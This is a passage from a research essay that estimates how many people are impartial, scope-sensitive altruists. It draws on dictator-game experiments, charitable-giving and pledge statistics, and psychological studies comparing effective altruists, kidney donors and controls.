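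Ignorance also explains part of the pattern. Schubert, Caviola and their colleagues asked laypeople to compare the most effective charities working on global poverty with average ones. Laypeople typically said the most effective charities save 1.5 to 2 times as many lives per dollar, while experts estimated 100 times. In related studies, only five of 170 people could name a charity that experts rate as highly effective. Some people also get the arithmetic wrong. Caviola and colleagues report that many donors think saving one life for certain is more effective than a 10% chance of saving 100, although the gamble saves ten lives on average.

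To test whether people give to less effective charities out of ignorance or preference, the researchers had participants divide $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one. Without further information, 37% gave everything to the effective charity. That rose to 56% among participants who learned of the hundredfold difference in effectiveness, while the other 44% still gave some of the money to the average charity. Someone who splits the $100 equally does just over half the good they could have done.

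In a replication with 1,403 American online workers, Chan and Feldman's *Factors impacting effective altruism* also found that people give part of their donation to a less efficient charity. In the original research, by Baron and Szymanska (2011), many people did so knowingly, since the division they considered right differed from the one they considered most efficient. They may think dividing the money is fairer, or enjoy helping twice. But a person who gives $90 to the effective charity and $10 to the other is still sensitive to numbers, so the 56% probably understates how many people meet the weak definition of scope sensitivity.

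People also keep some other preferences after being given information. On average, participants favoured a charity that distributes medicine after earthquakes over one that treats recurring illnesses, although they thought the two were about equally effective. Such a preference is harmless when the options really are equally effective. Anyone estimating the number of impartial, scope-sensitive altruists needs to know how large a difference in effectiveness would overcome it. Finding out would require a series of choices in which the gap grows from 10% to perhaps a hundredfold.

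### From averages to individuals

You can't tell from an average value of *b* how many people are scope-sensitive. Suppose 100 people say what they would pay to help ten strangers, and later what they would pay to help a hundred. Ninety of them offer $10 both times, while the other ten offer $1 per stranger, so $10 and then $100. The average payment rises from $10 to $19, which gives a *b* of 0.28, although everyone has a *b* of either 0 or 1. The averages would be the same if all 100 people offered $10 and then $19, each with a *b* of 0.28. Even if the average didn't rise at all, a minority could be scope-sensitive but already offering as much as they could afford.

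Studies in which each person sees only one number can't resolve this, because *b* can't be calculated for each individual. Studies in which people choose between options do give a share of individuals, but that share depends heavily on the task.

| Task | Scope-sensitive answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Set a minimum number of lives for a $10 million grant, one disease at a time | The same number for every disease | 28% |
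| Feed 102 people out of 115 or 105 out of 247 | Feed the 105 | 33% |
| Divide $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one | Everything to the effective one | 37% |
| Say which refugee camp is the better place to save 4,500 lives | Neither | 42% |
| Divide the $100 after learning of the hundredfold difference | Everything to the effective one | 56% |
| Rank treatments that save 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 people | By lives saved | 60% |
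| Choose a principle for distributing aid | In proportion to the number in need | 76% |

The samples were mostly students, and several were very small. In a sample of 36 people, a result of 33% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 50%. Participants also gave up little in any of the tasks, because they were spending imaginary or fixed sums, and no task made them choose between a larger number of strangers and someone they cared about.

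The share of people who are *consistently* sensitive must be lower than the higher figures in the table. Among the students who imagined running a medical charity, 28% used a constant number of lives in one task and 60% ranked by lives saved in the other. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues did not publish how many did both, so that share could be anywhere from 0% to 28%. Of the 36 Viennese participants, between two and 12 (6% to 33%) both endorsed proportional aid and chose to feed more people.

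Data on the same people across many choices would narrow these ranges. Each participant would need to value groups of several sizes, with unrelated questions in between so that they couldn't copy or scale up their last answer, and then repeat the exercise some weeks later. None of the experiments on lives, camps or charities described here reports how many participants were all three of sensitive to numbers, impartial and willing to make a sacrifice, so that share can't be calculated from them.

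## Measuring what people do when helping costs them

Most participants in the experiments on lives, camps and charities were spending imaginary money or somebody else's. Economists add a cost by letting people keep whatever they don't give away. In a dictator game, one participant divides real money between herself and an anonymous stranger, who has no say. If the researchers also vary how much the stranger gains from each dollar she gives up, her choices show how much she will sacrifice and whether that depends on how much good it does.

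In *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026), participants chose lotteries and delayed payments for another person, sometimes for free and sometimes at their own expense. The costly choices identified selfish participants whom the free choices missed, and even the unselfish participants chose differently when they had to pay. In a dictator game, the man who gives everyone else a weight of 0.001 would have to give up money to appear impartial.

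### Dividing tokens at different prices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran such a game with 176 students from economics courses. In each decision, a student had between 40 and 100 tokens to keep or pass to another student. A token was worth between one and four points, at 10 cents a point, and its value often depended on who ended up with it. Every student made at least eight decisions. The researchers then chose one decision at random and carried it out, so any choice to give could cost the student money.

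Andreoni and Miller compared the students with three simple types. A selfish person maximises their own payoff, an equalising person maximises the smaller of their own payoff and the stranger's, and a total-maximising person maximises the sum of the two.

Suppose a student has 60 tokens, each worth one point if she keeps it and two if she passes it to a student she doesn't know. Each point is worth 10 cents. A selfish student keeps all the tokens and earns $6. An equalising student keeps 40 and passes 20, so each student gets 40 points, or $4. A total-maximising student passes all 60, because the $12 this gives the other student is the largest total possible. The table adds a second budget, in which a token is worth two points if kept and one if passed.

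| Type | Worth 1 if kept, 2 if passed | Worth 2 if kept, 1 if passed |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Keeps 60: $6 for herself, $0 for the stranger | Keeps 60: $12 for herself, $0 for the stranger |
| Equalising | Keeps 40: $4 each | Keeps 20: $4 each |
| Total-maximising | Keeps 0: $0 for herself, $12 for the stranger | Keeps 60: $12 for herself, $0 for the stranger |

In the second budget, total-maximisers do exactly what selfish people do, so a game with only one price can't reliably tell them apart.

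Of the 176 students, 40 were perfectly selfish (22.7%), 25 always equalised (14.2%) and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them (6.2%). Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the type their choices came closest to, which brought the totals to 47.2% for the selfish type, 30.4% for the equalising type and 22.4% for the third. Most students chose consistently. Only 18 (10.2%) contradicted themselves, most of them trivially, compared with at least 78% of simulated students who picked at random.

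Even the 6.2% may overstate how many gave the stranger equal weight. A student who values a dollar for the stranger at only 51 cents for herself would still pass every token when passing doubles its value, because the stranger's two dollars are worth $1.02 to her. She would keep every token when tokens are worth the same to both people. A student who wanted only to maximise the total could divide those tokens in any way. Six of the 11 kept them all, three split them evenly, one split the smaller sum but kept the larger, and one gave them all away. The six may have valued both people equally and broken the tie in their own favour, or they may have valued a dollar for the stranger at little more than half a dollar for themselves.

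Some people would rather have less than see a stranger get more than they do. In an extra task, 34 of the students could reduce their own payoff and a stranger's together, but couldn't change how the total was split. Eight reduced both payoffs at least once, usually when the stranger's share was larger.

### A broader sample, and some elites

The students were probably unusual, since they had all chosen to study economics. In *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014) ran a similar game online with 1,002 adults from 47 states. The participants weren't a random sample, but they ranged in age from 19 to 91 and included people who hadn't finished high school. Each made 50 decisions by clicking on a line, with up to $50 at stake.

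With 50 decisions per person, Fisman and colleagues could fit a formula to each participant:

*U* = [*α* *s*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *α*) *o*<sup>*ρ*</sup>]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

Here *α* is the weight that a person gives to her own payoff. It is 1 for someone perfectly selfish and ½ for someone who gives the stranger equal weight, whom the researchers call fair-minded. *ρ* describes how she trades off equality against the total payoff. At 1 she cares only about the total, and as *ρ* becomes very negative she cares only about equality. Most people fall in between. With 60 tokens that double in value when passed, a fair-minded person with a *ρ* of ½ would keep 20 and pass 40. At 10 cents a point, she gets $2 and the stranger gets $8. Their total of $10 is $2 less than the largest possible.

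The researchers counted 330 people (32.9%) as fair-minded because their choices were statistically compatible with an *α* of ½. By a similar test, 151 (15.1%) were selfish. Among the fair-minded, 120 leaned clearly towards a larger total and 63 towards equality. So, roughly speaking, 12% of the sample gave a stranger equal weight and cared about the amount of good done. But only two or three people (the paper gives both numbers) maximised the total almost exactly, while 85 nearly always equalised. The share of impartial, scope-sensitive altruists is therefore 12% or 0.3%, depending on how close to the pure type people have to be.

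Careless clicking could inflate the larger figures. Someone who clicks at random spends about half of each budget on the stranger whatever the price, so their *α* is estimated at about ½ and they look fair-minded. Most participants were far more consistent than random clickers, but about a quarter had consistency scores of 0.80 or less out of 1, as did 90% of simulated random clickers. But random clicking wouldn't usually make someone appear to favour the larger total, so it is more of a problem for the 32.9% than for the 12%.

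In two studies, elite students were less altruistic than other Americans but more inclined to favour a larger total over equality. Boston University's *Why Money Flows Uphill* describes a version of the game with 208 students at Yale Law School. More than 30% of them kept nearly everything, about twice the share among Americans in general. Yet those who leaned towards a larger total outnumbered those who leaned towards equality by four to one, while the general sample split about evenly. In *Social preferences of future physicians*, Li, Dow and Kariv (2017) found a similar pattern when they compared 503 medical students with other Americans of about the same age. Students at top-ranked medical schools and those heading for the best-paid specialties were less altruistic than their peers.

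So people who care about efficiency aren't necessarily generous. A researcher who measured only concern for efficiency at Yale would find plenty of people who seemed to maximise the total, but many of them would choose the larger total only when they were the ones receiving it. Wealth may be part of the reason. In *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016*, Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues (2023) report that people whose household income had risen became more self-interested, although other things in their lives may have changed too.

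### How close the game comes

Of the three types, the total-maximiser most resembles an impartial, scope-sensitive altruist. She gives up all her money when, and only when, a stranger would gain more from it than she would lose. Equalisers also treat themselves and the stranger alike, but they choose $4 each when the stranger could have had $12. In the other budget, they give up $8 so that the stranger gets $4. An impartial person might accept that loss if the stranger were much poorer, but it makes little sense between two students.

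The resemblance is only partial, because the game has a single recipient. A student who gives more weight to $12 than to $6 for one person might not give more weight to helping a hundred people than to helping ten, and the previous section's experiments suggest that many wouldn't. The recipient is also a fellow student or a fellow American, so a total-maximiser could be impartial towards compatriots but indifferent to foreigners.

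The game can even count an effective altruist as selfish. Suppose she keeps all 60 tokens in the first budget and gives the $6 to a charity that does 100 times as much good per dollar as a fellow student would. She does 50 times as much good as she would have by passing $12 to the student, but the researchers see only that she kept everything. A moderately impartial person might also keep the money for herself.

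Other features of the game make people look more generous. The money is a windfall, and participants know that researchers will study their choices. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, students gave away 23% on average when each token was worth the same to both people. Andreoni and Miller cite two earlier experiments that used a stricter procedure to hide individual choices even from the experimenters, and participants in those gave away only 9% and 15% on average. We need evidence from outside the laboratory to find out what people do with money they think of as their own when nobody has set them a task.

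### From laboratory to bank account

Individuals gave $394.2 billion to American charities in 2025, according to Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). That was 1.7% of disposable income, down from 2.4% in 2000 and 2005, according to *As America Nears 250, Giving USA 2026 Highlights Changing Giving Trends* (2026). Gifts from foundations, companies and bequests brought the total to $617.2 billion, of which $33 billion, or 5%, went to "international affairs". Americans gave about $17,000 of every $1 million of disposable income to charity, and about $900 of that went to international causes if individuals gave them the same share as donors overall.

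The $900 is a rough measure of help for distant strangers. Devex's *Could US charitable giving eclipse the government as a source of aid?* (2025) explains that the category covers American nonprofits that describe themselves as working in international affairs. It can therefore include work that does little for poor people, and it leaves out what churches spend abroad from their general funds.

Few donors compare charities before they give. In Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* survey of 4,890 American adults in 2024, 54% said they had given to charity in the past year, but only 2% of these donors, or about 11,000 per million adults, had used a recognised charity evaluator. Nearly all of them named Charity Navigator, which rates charities of many kinds. Only two respondents named GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. That is about 400 per million adults, but with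 so few people the true rate could be from 50 to 1,500.

The organisation Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to whichever organisations they believe can do the most to improve others' lives. The wording covers both altruism and scope sensitivity, without requiring pledgers to give to their own community first. In November 2026, its *A powerful community of effective givers* listed 11,476 lifetime pledgers in 122 countries, or about 1.4 per million people worldwide. Even if they all lived in high-income countries, which have roughly 1.1 billion adults, the rate there would be only about ten per million adults. A stricter version, the Further Pledge, requires people to give away everything above an allowance they set themselves. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* reports that 22 people have taken it, fewer than three per billion.

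Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that pledgers and other donors record about $80 million a year with the organisation. That is equivalent to $200 for every $1 million that individuals give to American charities, but the figure for American donors alone must be smaller, because many of the donors live elsewhere. The $80 million excludes unreported gifts made directly to cost-effective charities, so the total that people give on grounds of cost-effectiveness is larger. The organisation can see the donations of only about 30% of its pledgers, so the number of pledges doesn't show how many people give a tenth of their income.

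Giving a kidney to a stranger is a different kind of sacrifice, because the donor undergoes surgery and lives with one kidney afterwards. Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) reports 6,521 donations from living people in the US in 2025, or about 24 per million adults. Most went to relatives, friends or other people the donor had in mind. Only a few hundred Americans a year give a kidney to whichever stranger needs it, roughly one or two per million adults. People can do this only once, so the yearly rate understates the size of the group. If the rate held steady for 50 years, between 50 and 100 of every million adults would do it.

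| What people did | Rate per million | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to any charity in the past year | 540,000 | US adults, 2024 |
| Gave, and used a recognised charity evaluator | 11,000 | US adults, 2024 |
| Named GiveWell as the evaluator | 400 | US survey respondents, 2024 |
| Gave a kidney to anyone | 24 a year | US adults, 2025 |
| Gave a kidney to a stranger | 1 to 2 a year | US adults, recent years |
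| Pledged at least 10% of their income | 1.4 | People worldwide, November 2026 |
| Pledged everything above an allowance | 0.003 | People worldwide, 2026 |

For comparison, 14% of American online workers, or 140,000 per million, averaged at least 5 on both expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus. None of the rows measures all three traits. Kidney donors make a large sacrifice for a stranger, but the operation usually helps one person, so donating is little evidence that they care about how many people they help. Similarly, someone may consult a charity evaluator only to avoid fraud and then give $20 to a local museum.

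### Why good people may do little

The pledge figure would be higher if more people knew about the pledge. Only about 1% of American adults, or 2.7 million people, clearly understand what effective altruism is. If these were the only people who could have pledged, and every pledger in the world were American, 0.4% of the 2.7 million would have pledged. That is thousands of times the worldwide rate, but it is still a small share, even though both assumptions exaggerate it. Ignorance of the movement therefore explains much of the gap between attitudes and pledges, but not all of it.

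People are also wrong about how rich they are. In a Rethink Priorities survey, Americans with household incomes between $50,000 and $80,000 before tax estimated, on average, that they were better off than 43% of the world's households. A family of four with $40,000 after tax is better off than about 79%. Someone who thinks she is slightly poorer than the typical person in the world may not see why she should be the one to give, even if she would give if she knew the truth.

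Knowing how their incomes compare globally might not be enough to persuade people to give. Rethink Priorities told another group of respondents that even average American incomes are high by global standards, and asked whether it was therefore possible and morally good for most Americans to give 10% to help people in poor countries. More people disagreed than agreed, and over three times as many disagreed strongly as agreed strongly. But the question combined two claims, so some who disagreed may have thought such giving admirable but unaffordable for most families.

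Counting large donors would miss people who can't afford to give much, like the nurse with debts in the first section. It would also miss a doctor who gives up a good salary to work in a refugee camp, and a person who would give generously if she didn't suspect that charities waste the money. Dictator games partly remove the first obstacle, because the researchers supply the money. In Fisman and colleagues' study, people with lower incomes were, if anything, more fair-minded.

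*As America Nears 250* cites a 2023 survey in which not being asked was a leading reason for not giving. In the same survey, 59% of people who had stopped giving despite household incomes above $70,000 agreed that others with significantly more money should give instead. That is harder to excuse, because the need remains if the richer people don't give, as Singer replied to the idea that nobody owes more than £5. An impartial altruist with money to spare would want to know whether the others were giving.

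### Why generous people may not be altruists

Behaviour can also make people look more altruistic than they are. Religious organisations received $151.6 billion in 2025, about a quarter of all American giving. Some of that money feeds the hungry, but some pays for buildings and clergy that serve the donors themselves. Some donors may also give mainly because their congregation expects it.

Status can distort the pledge figures too. Giving What We Can publishes pledgers' names to make large donations normal, but this also gives people a chance to be admired for pledging. Anyone who pledges purely for admiration doesn't count as an altruist here, however much good the money does.

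When a gift is tax-deductible, its size overstates what the donor gave up. A donor who can deduct her gifts from income taxed at 35% pays $650 to give $1,000. eJewishPhilanthropy (2026) reports that tax changes encouraged giving in 2025, and that experts expect new tax rules to depress giving among the wealthy from 2026. Tax relief works like a lower price of giving in the token game, and a total-maximiser would also give more when the price falls, so this pattern doesn't show that wealthy donors are selfish.

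Ignorance and poverty mainly cause measures that few people meet, such as the pledge, to miss altruists, while religion and tax relief mostly inflate broad measures, such as the amount given. Estimates based on the rarest kinds of conduct are therefore probably too low, and those based on the most common kinds are probably far too high.

### Splitting the difference

All-or-nothing choices can also miss people who would give some, but not all, of their money to a more effective charity. Caviola and Greene (2023), in *Boosting the Impact of Charitable Giving with Donation Bundling and Micromatching*, asked people to name their favourite charity and then let them choose between it and a highly effective charity that experts recommended. When people could also divide the money between the two, the effective charities received 76% more.

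This can happen without anyone becoming more devoted to effectiveness. Suppose 100 people have $100 each to donate, and 20 choose the effective charity while 80 choose their favourite. The effective charity gets $2,000. Suppose researchers then add the option of an equal split, and 10 of the 20 and 40 of the 80 take it. The effective charity now gets $1,000 from the 10 who still give it everything and $2,500 from the 50 who split, so its total rises by 75%. Yet if we counted only the people who gave it everything, adding the split would appear to halve the number who put effectiveness first, from 20 to 10.

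Caviola and Greene suggest that people like to split donations because giving half to a favourite charity feels nearly as good as giving the full amount. If $50 for the local animal shelter gives a donor most of the warm glow that $100 would, she can send the other $50 where it does the most good and lose little satisfaction. On this explanation, a donor who splits her gift cares somewhat about effectiveness but hasn't had to give up much for it.

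Caviola and Greene also offered to top up donations, adding more when a larger share went to the effective charity. This raised donations to effective charities by another 55%. They then built a website, Giving Multiplier, on the same principle, and it raised more than $1.5 million in its first 14 months. Its donors gave their own money, which is better evidence of willingness to sacrifice than choices about money that researchers supply. But these donors were people who had found a site that promotes effective giving, so their donations don't show what share of the public would do the same.

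A donor who splits probably isn't impartial by the strict standard, because she gives $50 to a charity she believes does less good. Whether she meets the moderate standard depends on why the other charity is her favourite. If it is the hospice that looked after her father, she may regard the gift as something she owes to people close to her, and still weigh all strangers equally with the rest of her money. If she just likes its advertisements, she is favouring some strangers over others who need the money more. Researchers could distinguish these donors by asking why they prefer their favourite charity.

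## What distinguishes the strongest altruists

Giving Multiplier's donors spent their own money, but for many people a gift of $50 or $100 is a small sacrifice. A few people give up far more for strangers, and studying them could show which traits to look for in everyone else. Ordinary surveys include too few of these people to study. Even if 100 of every million American adults give a kidney to a stranger at some point in their lives, a survey of 5,600 adults will probably not include any. Finding 65 would require surveying about 650,000 adults. So psychologists recruit them directly, through transplant organisations or the effective altruism movement's own channels, and compare them with members of the public.

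### Effective altruists and organ donors

Kyle Law and his colleagues surveyed 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, and 176 controls who were neither. Psychologists call the donors extraordinary altruists, a term for people who have made a rare and substantial sacrifice for a stranger. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* reports the results on moral values, and Law and his colleagues published those on empathy and reasoning a few months later. Both papers describe the same 360 people, so neither is an independent check on the other.

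The effective altruists were self-identified and came from places like the Effective Altruism Forum, Giving What We Can's Slack workspace and Peter Singer's Twitter account. The donors came from a university laboratory's network, and the researchers had independent confirmation of their donations. All 65 donors had given a kidney, and seven had also given part of their liver. The controls came from Prolific in two batches, one resembling the effective altruists in nationality, gender and age, and the other resembling the donors.

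The groups differed in sex and age as well as altruism. Two thirds of the effective altruists were men and their average age was 32, while two thirds of the donors were women and their average age was 53. The main analyses compare each group with all 176 controls, whose average age was 37, so the donors were about 16 years older on average than the controls. Law and colleagues also compared each group with its own set of controls and found the same general pattern.

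The table shows how far each group's average was from the controls', in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 puts the average member of a group above 69% of controls, and a difference of 1 puts them above 84%.

| Measure | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
| Expansive altruism | +0.94 | +0.51 |
| Effectiveness-focus | +1.06 | −0.43 |
| Choosing money for someone else over a smaller sum for oneself | +0.66 | +1.24 |
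| Choosing life-saving charities over life-improving ones | +0.73 | +0.48 |
| Share of income donated (self-reported) | +1.01 | +0.58 |

Only the effective altruists scored above the controls on all five measures. Although the donors scored low on effectiveness-focus, they picked the life-saving charity more often than the controls did when they had to choose. Participants made 16 such choices at no cost to themselves, and one of the choices led to a real donation of $1. The task also favoured the effective altruists, who may have recognised charities that their movement recommends, such as the Malaria Consortium.

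Kidney donors tend to be generous in other ways too. On average, the donors reported giving 10.5% of their income to charity, compared with 15.6% for the effective altruists and 3.7% for the controls. *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, an earlier study of kidney donors, notes that they also tend to give blood and volunteer, and that giving an organ to a stranger without payment meets even the strictest definitions of altruism. But the self-reported figures are probably inflated. The controls said they spent 9% of their time volunteering, or about ten hours a week if they were awake 16 hours a day. The effective altruists said 24%, or about 27 hours.

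### Wider concern, and a taste for hard trade-offs

Both groups scored higher than the controls on the Moral Expansiveness Scale, the questionnaire with four nested circles. They showed more concern for outgroups, stigmatised people and even villains, and for animals such as chimpanzees that clearly have feelings. The effective altruists also showed more concern for simpler animals. Neither group differed from the controls in concern for plants or natural environments, so the two groups weren't just rating everything higher.

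The effective altruists scored even higher than the donors on impartial beneficence. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, had already found that kidney donors score higher on it than other people. Their donors also cared more than other people about preventing harm, but this difference did not reappear in the 2025 study. Both the effective altruists and the donors in the 2025 study put less weight on fairness than the controls did, probably because the fairness questions mix equal treatment with rewarding people for what they contribute, and people who give a kidney to a stranger do so regardless of what the stranger has contributed.

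The groups differed in their acceptance of instrumental harm, which means harming some people to help a greater number. The effective altruists scored 0.96 standard deviations above the controls and 1.18 above the donors, although their movement's founding texts reject such harm. *Mapping the moral architecture* suggests that some respondents may have been signalling loyalty to utilitarian ideas they would never act on. The result also resembles the one for moral philosophers, who tend to accept or reject both halves of the Oxford scale together. Strong altruism doesn't require accepting instrumental harm, since the donors endorse sacrifice for strangers but accept no more harm than anyone else.

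People who have pledged a tenth of their income look more like the effective altruists. Matti Wilks, Jessica McCurdy and Paul Bloom compared Giving What We Can pledgers with people from the same countries, in a study of 536 participants. The pledgers were more morally expansive, scored higher on both halves of the Oxford scale, and were readier to change their minds in response to evidence, but they scored lower on maximising. PsyPost suggests that they may act on principle rather than always seeking the best outcome for themselves. Someone can compare charities carefully and still buy the first decent phone she sees. The study didn't measure income, so some of the differences could reflect who can afford to pledge.

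Among effective altruists, neither moral expansiveness scores nor impartial beneficence scores predicted the share of income or time they reported giving. Moral expansiveness did predict choosing life-saving charities, which fits the idea that values affect where committed people give more than how much they give.

### How generosity falls with distance

Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University who worked on both of Law's papers, has studied kidney donors for more than a decade. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (Rhoads, Vekaria et al., 2023), one of her larger projects, compared 207 controls with 347 altruists of six kinds: people who had given a kidney to a stranger, people who had given one to a particular person, liver donors, bone marrow donors, humanitarian aid workers, and people who had won a medal for risking their lives to save someone.

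Honesty-humility, roughly an unwillingness to gain at other people's expense, set the altruists apart most consistently. Five of the six groups scored higher on it than the controls, and the sixth, with only 12 liver donors, was too small to show whether they differed. Four groups also felt less personal distress in emergencies. Rhoads and colleagues asked two samples of about 200 American adults what such altruists are like, and the respondents did not predict this pattern.

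Participants also did a task that measures social discounting, the fall in generosity as social distance grows. They imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their closest friend or relative at number 1 to someone at number 100 whom they might recognise but not know by name. For seven positions on the list, they chose repeatedly between keeping an amount of money and giving it up for that person. The amounts that people will give up usually follow a curve:

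*v* = *V*<sub>0</sub> / (1 + *kN*)

Here *v* is the amount a person will give up, *V*<sub>0</sub> is the amount before any discounting, *N* is social distance and *k* is how steeply generosity falls as *N* increases. For someone who treats everyone on the list alike, *k* is 0 and the curve is flat.

In the fitted model, *V*<sub>0</sub> is $85.50 and distance starts at zero for the closest person, so person 100 has an *N* of 99. The baseline *k* is 0.061 for controls, before adjustment for age and sex, and about a quarter of that, 0.016, for people who gave a kidney to a stranger. A typical person will therefore give up 85.5 / (1 + 0.061 × 99), or about $12, for person 100, and a donor about $33.

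| Position on the list | Typical person | Kidney donor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $86 | $86 |
| 10 | $55 | $75 |
| 20 | $40 | $65 |
| 50 | $21 | $48 |
| 100 | $12 | $33 |

The first row is the same for both groups because the model uses the same starting amount for everyone. The size of the gap in later rows is uncertain because only 58 controls did the task. The donors' *k* could be anywhere from a tenth to two thirds of the controls'.

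Even so, the average donor in the table is far from impartial by the strict standard. She gives up less than 40% as much for person 100 as for the person closest to her, although she has given a kidney to somebody who isn't on the list. Differences in the recipients' need probably explain much of this contrast. A stranger with failing kidneys will benefit enormously from a transplant, but nothing in the task suggests that person 100 is short of money.

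Effective altruists were 0.58 standard deviations less generous than organ donors in Law's version of the task, even though they reported larger donations to charity. Some may have reasoned like the woman who kept her 60 tokens so she could give the money to a better cause.

A low *k* doesn't make someone an altruist, since a person who would give up only $1 for anybody on the list has a *k* of 0. *Social discounting of pain* supports a model with separate numbers for how fast a person's generosity falls with social distance and how altruistic they are at any distance.

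People who gave a kidney to a particular person also discounted less than the controls, and the study did not find a clear difference between their *k* and that of people who gave to strangers. In the US, donors to a particular person are about ten times as common as donors to strangers. Counting only donors to strangers may therefore miss many people with a similar disposition who happened to have a sick relative or friend.

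### Reasoning in place of empathy?

The psychologist Paul Bloom and other critics of empathy argue that feeling what others feel is a poor guide to helping them, because it favours people who are near or similar and hardly responds to numbers. If they are right, one might expect the people who help strangers most to rely on reasoning and keep their feelings in check. Law and colleagues tested both capacities, again comparing each group with the controls.

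| Measure | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for people who suffer | −0.08 | +0.45 |
| Recognising emotions in written statements | −0.69 | −0.03 |
| Low score for callousness and selfishness | +0.11 | +0.98 |
| Enjoying effortful thinking | +0.54 | +0.22 |
| Solving problems with a tempting wrong answer | +0.52 | −0.40 |
| Avoiding common errors, for example about probability | +0.52 | +0.42 |

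Differences smaller than 0.25 could be due to chance. The effective altruists partly fit the critics' picture, because they reasoned better than the controls and were worse at recognising emotions. But they reported as much concern for suffering people as anyone else. The pledgers didn't seem bad at reading emotions, and The NonProfit Times' *Revenue And Characteristics Of Donors With Empathy* reports that they were better than other people at identifying fearful faces.

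The organ donors, by contrast, had more concern for others, were much less callous, and did worse than the controls on problems whose intuitive answer is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. In earlier brain scans, donors' responses to someone else's distress overlapped more with their responses to their own. But empathy isn't a universal mark of strong altruism. In Rhoads and colleagues' study, no measure of it distinguished more than three of the six groups from the controls.

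Law and colleagues also tested whether empathy and reasoning predicted helping within each group, with both in the same analysis. Among effective altruists, people one standard deviation higher in empathy chose life-saving charities more often, by 0.32 standard deviations, and the figure for reasoning was 0.41. Among donors, the figures were 0.33 for empathy and 0.28 for reasoning. Neither detectably predicted these choices among controls. But controls with more empathy reported donating a larger share of their income (0.25), while those who scored higher on reasoning reported donating a smaller share (−0.20).

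Among the effective altruists, better reasoners also reported giving less (−0.31 for money and −0.42 for time). Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning may draw attention to what else one could do with the money. Careless responses could also explain the result. The survey paid $15 and recruited effective altruists online, and the researchers discarded 87 of their 206 completed responses because of failed attention checks or duplicate internet addresses, compared with only one of the donors' 66. Any careless respondents who remained would have moved the sliders for money and time more or less at random, to about 50% on average, and scored badly on reasoning. A few of them could make poor reasoners look generous and inflate the 15.6% of income that effective altruists reported giving.

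People can be strong altruists without replacing empathy with reasoning. The donors are good evidence of this, and even the effective altruists don't lack concern. But Bloom's position is more defensible than Law and colleagues imply. He objects to sharing other people's feelings, not to caring about them, and his book is subtitled *The Case for Rational Compassion*. Law and colleagues' overall empathy score combines concern, awareness of one's own emotions and low psychopathy, none of which requires feeling somebody else's pain. The donors also reported less personal distress than the controls (by 0.68 standard deviations), as one would expect of people who care without being overwhelmed. The brain scans are better evidence against Bloom, since they do suggest shared feeling.

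Reasoning may still be needed for scope sensitivity. Among both effective altruists and donors, people who scored higher on reasoning were more focused on effectiveness, and empathy made no detectable difference. Among the controls, better reasoners were more focused on effectiveness only if they were also high in empathy. That last result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it makes sense, because someone who is good at working out which charity saves more lives has little reason to do so unless he cares about those lives.

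### Strangers at the expense of one's own?

People can care more about strangers without caring less about friends, but their money, time and kidneys are limited. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger can't give it to her daughter ten years later. If only people with weak ties are strong altruists, impartial, scope-sensitive altruists will be a smaller share of the population than if ordinary, loyal people could be strong altruists too.

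The effective altruists provide the best evidence that the strongest altruists have weak personal ties. They valued family loyalty less than either of the other groups did, and showed less concern for friends and family on the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Effective altruists who valued family loyalty more scored lower on expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus, and chose life-saving charities less often. Controls who valued family loyalty more were less approving of people who helped distant strangers instead of someone close.

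The donors showed about as much concern for friends and family as the controls. They scored lower than the controls on a general measure of loyalty, but higher on loyalty to their groups when a questionnaire measured it separately from loyalty to family. In Amormino, Ploe and Marsh's earlier study, donors were no less loyal than other people. Law and colleagues cite research in which people close to such donors didn't report poorer relationships with them.

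In all three of Law's groups, people who valued group loyalty more scored *higher* on expansive altruism, even after adjusting for other values, including family loyalty. This suggests that a sense of obligation to a community can extend beyond it. Because of the adjustment, it doesn't mean that clannish people are more altruistic. Perhaps some respondents were thinking of a very large group, such as humanity, when they answered. Dolan (2026) describes a similar pattern in a political study, in which left-leaning people extended their concern further outward than others but still put friends and family first.

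These findings suggest that altruism towards strangers need not come at the expense of loyalty. It seems to for some effective altruists, at least in what they say they value, but not for most donors. Loyal people can therefore meet the moderate standard of impartiality.

Other people may still penalise them. *Biased benevolence* (Law, Campbell and Gaesser, 2021) found that when someone helped a distant person to the detriment of someone closer, participants thought worse of the helper's relationships and cooperated less with the helper. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) warns that effective altruists may face similar obstacles. This could discourage people with the trait from acting on it, or at least from telling anyone.

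### What the comparisons leave open

All these studies measured people after they had joined, pledged or donated. Wide moral concern may lead people to give a kidney, but giving one may also change how they see themselves and strangers. Effective altruists may have picked up some of their attitudes from the movement. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test a very large number of people and then see who donates or joins.

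Experiments can at least show whether people's moral concern can change. *A Brief Compassion Focused Therapy Intervention Can Increase Moral Expansiveness* (2024) reports that a short seminar on compassion can widen people's moral circles. Researchers randomly assigned 48 people to the seminar and 54 to a waiting list. But the people in the seminar knew they were being trained in compassion, which may have affected their answers. Moving chimpanzees to a more central circle also demands much less of a person than donating an organ.

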